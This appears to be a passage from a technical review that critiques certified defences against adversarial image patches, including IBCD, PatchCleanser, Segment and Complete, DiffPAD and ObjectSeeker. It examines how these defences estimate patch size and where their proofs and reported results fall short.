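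Real classifiers are more complicated, but a white-box attacker could optimise a patch against the network and both sets of masks. Nobody seems to have published such an attack on IBCD or a repaired proof.

Yang and colleagues make their assumption to prepare for the strongest possible patch. A patch that misleads the classifier whenever any of its pixels is visible is the worst case for a fixed set of masks, but the easiest case for an estimator, because it causes an error under every mask that is too small. A patch's size is harder to estimate if the classifier sometimes gives the right label while part of the patch is visible.

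### What a valid proof would need

A certificate for IBCD at patch size p would have to cover every image the attacker can produce with a patch of that size. One way to prove it is to show that the estimate never falls below p on these images, and that the clean image passes PatchCleanser's check at every estimate the attacker can cause. The second condition matters because an attacker may also benefit from an overestimate, which can make the masks wide enough to hide the object.

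A similar problem arose in randomized smoothing when some methods began choosing the noise level separately for each input. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that these methods' certificates had no formal justification. The usual proof compares the clean and attacked images under the same noise distribution, as *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) also stresses. If the attack can change the noise level, the two images effectively go to different classifiers. Súkeník and colleagues recovered a valid certificate by strictly limiting how quickly the noise level may vary between inputs. IBCD has no comparable limit on how far a patch can move its estimate.

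### The estimates and their cost

The table shows the results Yang and colleagues report for a vision transformer on ImageNet. The last column shows results for a simple alternative, in which the defender always uses masks for 110×110 patches. These follow from their result at that size, because those masks also hide every smaller patch.

| Patch size | Share of image | Average estimate | Certified, size known | Certified, average estimate | Certified, always assuming 110 |
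|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30×30 | 1.8% | 51 | 57.9% | 53.3% | 22.0% |
| 50×50 | 5.0% | 85 | 53.2% | 31.9% | 22.0% |
| 70×70 | 9.8% | 107 | 43.4% | 22.9% | 22.0% |
| 90×90 | 16.1% | 131 | 31.7% | 15.6% | 22.0% |
| 110×110 | 24.1% | 141 | 22.0% | 9.6% | 22.0% |

The estimates are high mainly because IBCD returns the width of a mask, and the masks in this experiment were 40 pixels apart. To hide a 50-pixel patch wherever it is, such masks must be 50 + 40 − 1 = 89 pixels wide, close to the average estimate of 85. PatchCleanser then treats the estimate as the patch size and widens its own masks further. Subtracting the extra 39 pixels from the estimate would be unsafe, because a 51-pixel mask may happen to hide a 30-pixel patch completely, and the corrected estimate would then be only 12 pixels.

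The word "certified" is too strong for the fifth column. Yang and colleagues averaged the estimates for each patch size, rounded up where necessary, and ran PatchCleanser's check at that single size, rather than checking each image at the sizes IBCD might choose for it. They also did not optimise any patches. They assumed that a patch always misleads the classifier while any of it is visible, so the experiment could not have revealed the underestimates described above.

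Even with these idealised patches, the average makes the defence look stronger than it is against an attacker who can choose the location. A 30-pixel patch over columns 39 to 68 is not fully covered by any mask narrower than 69 pixels, so the estimate must be at least 69. PatchCleanser certifies 43.4% of images at an assumed size of 70, ten percentage points less than at the average estimate.

The transformer's CIFAR-10 results are of little use for judging IBCD, because the classifier probably wasn't working properly. Its clean accuracy was between 9.8% and 13.4%, about what random guessing achieves with ten classes, while Xiang and colleagues obtained 98.7% with a transformer and PatchCleanser. Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that transformers suit double masking better than ResNets, because the estimates changed the transformer's accuracy less. Their ResNet-50 worked on clean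 images, with 87.8% accuracy when set up for 3×3 patches (0.9% of the image). Its certified accuracy at that size fell from 20.6% to 0.8% when the average estimate, rounded up to 9, replaced the true size.

### Always assuming the largest size

Always assuming the largest size looks worse than IBCD for small patches, at 22.0% against 53.3% for 30×30. The two are nearly equal at 70×70, and assuming the largest size does better for patches of 90×90 and above. It also skips the search, and its figure is a real certificate for every patch up to 110×110.

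IBCD loses its advantage on small patches if the defender requires a proof that the label is right. If an image passes PatchCleanser's check with IBCD's largest masks, the first round of double masking already gives the right label, whatever the patch, so the defender could return that label and stop. Later rounds add information about the patch but can't improve the label.

The higher certified accuracy would have to come from images that pass only with smaller masks, perhaps because the largest ones hide the dog. For these images, the first round may find no agreement, or agreement on a wrong label, which IBCD then records as the true one. The theorem about the estimate doesn't apply to them, even if every visible patch pixel causes an error.

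### Merging the masks for several sizes

*Segment and Complete* presents a defence for object detectors that allows for several possible patch sizes. A neural network called the segmenter first marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. An attacker may fool it into missing some, so a second step fills in the likely square.

For a known patch size s, this second step checks every s×s square in the image. It counts the pixels where the square differs from the segmenter's output, including marked pixels outside the square, and divides by s². It masks every square for which the result is at most a tolerance γ. If the segmenter's error on the true patch is within γ, the true patch is one of the masked squares, so it is completely covered.

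When the patch size is unknown, the defence computes masks for each size on a list of candidates and merges them all. The list was 25, 50, 75 and 100 pixels for xView, a collection of overhead images, with 125 added for MS-COCO. The guarantee requires the true size to be on the list and the segmenter's error to be within γ. Merging handles uncertainty about size well, but the proof does not bound the segmenter's error on an attacked image.

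Choosing γ is also a problem. If γ is too low, no square may qualify, and if it is too high, the defence masks much of the image. In practice the defence starts at 0.1 and raises γ until it finds something to mask, so, as with IBCD, a patch that appears small can end the search too early. Suppose a 100×100 patch causes the segmenter to mark only a 50×50 square inside it. That square exactly matches a candidate of size 50, so the search stops at 0.1 and masks little more than the square. The segmenter has missed 7,500 of the patch's 10,000 pixels, so only a γ of at least 0.75 would guarantee that the mask covers the whole patch.

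The defence's results were good at the time. On MS-COCO, average precision on clean images was 49.0% with or without the defence. Under an attack adapted to the defence, 100×100 patches reduced it to 44.0%, compared with 14.4% for the undefended detector. Most of this gain came from training the segmenter on attacks against itself, and filling in squares added 3.5 points. But the square patches in these tests all had sizes on the candidate list, and the attack was only the strongest the researchers had found. In their 2025 benchmark, Zheng and colleagues report that adaptive attacks easily bypass the defence.

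### Estimating size from restoration error

A later estimator, *DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. It shrinks the incoming image, restores it with the diffusion model and compares the result with the original. Shrinking and restoring usually changes an adversarial patch more than the rest of the image. DiffPAD counts the pixels that change by more than a threshold, takes that count as the patch's area, and slides a square of this area over the image to find the best match. It then fills in the square from its surroundings.

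The threshold depends on the total restoration error. To support this choice, the paper offers a theorem showing that, with high probability, the error is at most a constant times the patch's area plus another constant. A large error therefore implies a minimum patch area, but the theorem doesn't help a defender rule out large patches, because a small error is compatible with a patch of any size.

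DiffPAD raised a ConvNeXt classifier's accuracy on ImageNet under one standard attack from 4.7% to 82.3%, with the same accuracy on clean images. Under attacks that approximate gradients through the defence, accuracy on a third classifier stayed at 88% or above. Fu and colleagues set the threshold rule using patches covering 3%, 5% and 7% of the image, and measured location accuracy at the same three sizes. The overlap between the estimated and true squares, divided by their combined area, averaged 80% to 87%. That is accurate enough to disrupt most patches, but a masking proof requires the mask to cover every pixel of the patch.

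### Avoiding the estimate

*Concept-Based Masking* (2025) also treats the size as unknown, though it assumes that the patch is much smaller than the image. *ObjectSeeker* (2022), a certified defence, doesn't need even that assumption when it processes an image. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image and, for each line, masks one half and runs an object detector on the other. Any line that misses the patch leaves one half free of it, whatever the patch's size or shape. This suits object detection because one of the halves often contains a whole object. It would probably work less well for classifying a photograph of one large object, since each half would contain only part of it.

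Some facts about an attack can be proved from the attacked image alone. MRCert, the defence of Zhou and colleagues, can also determine whether a patched image contains one harmful patch or two, if the clean image meets its four-mask condition. The condition depends only on the clean image, so the attacker can't affect it by changing the patch's contents. But MRCert needs an assumed patch size before it can count patches.
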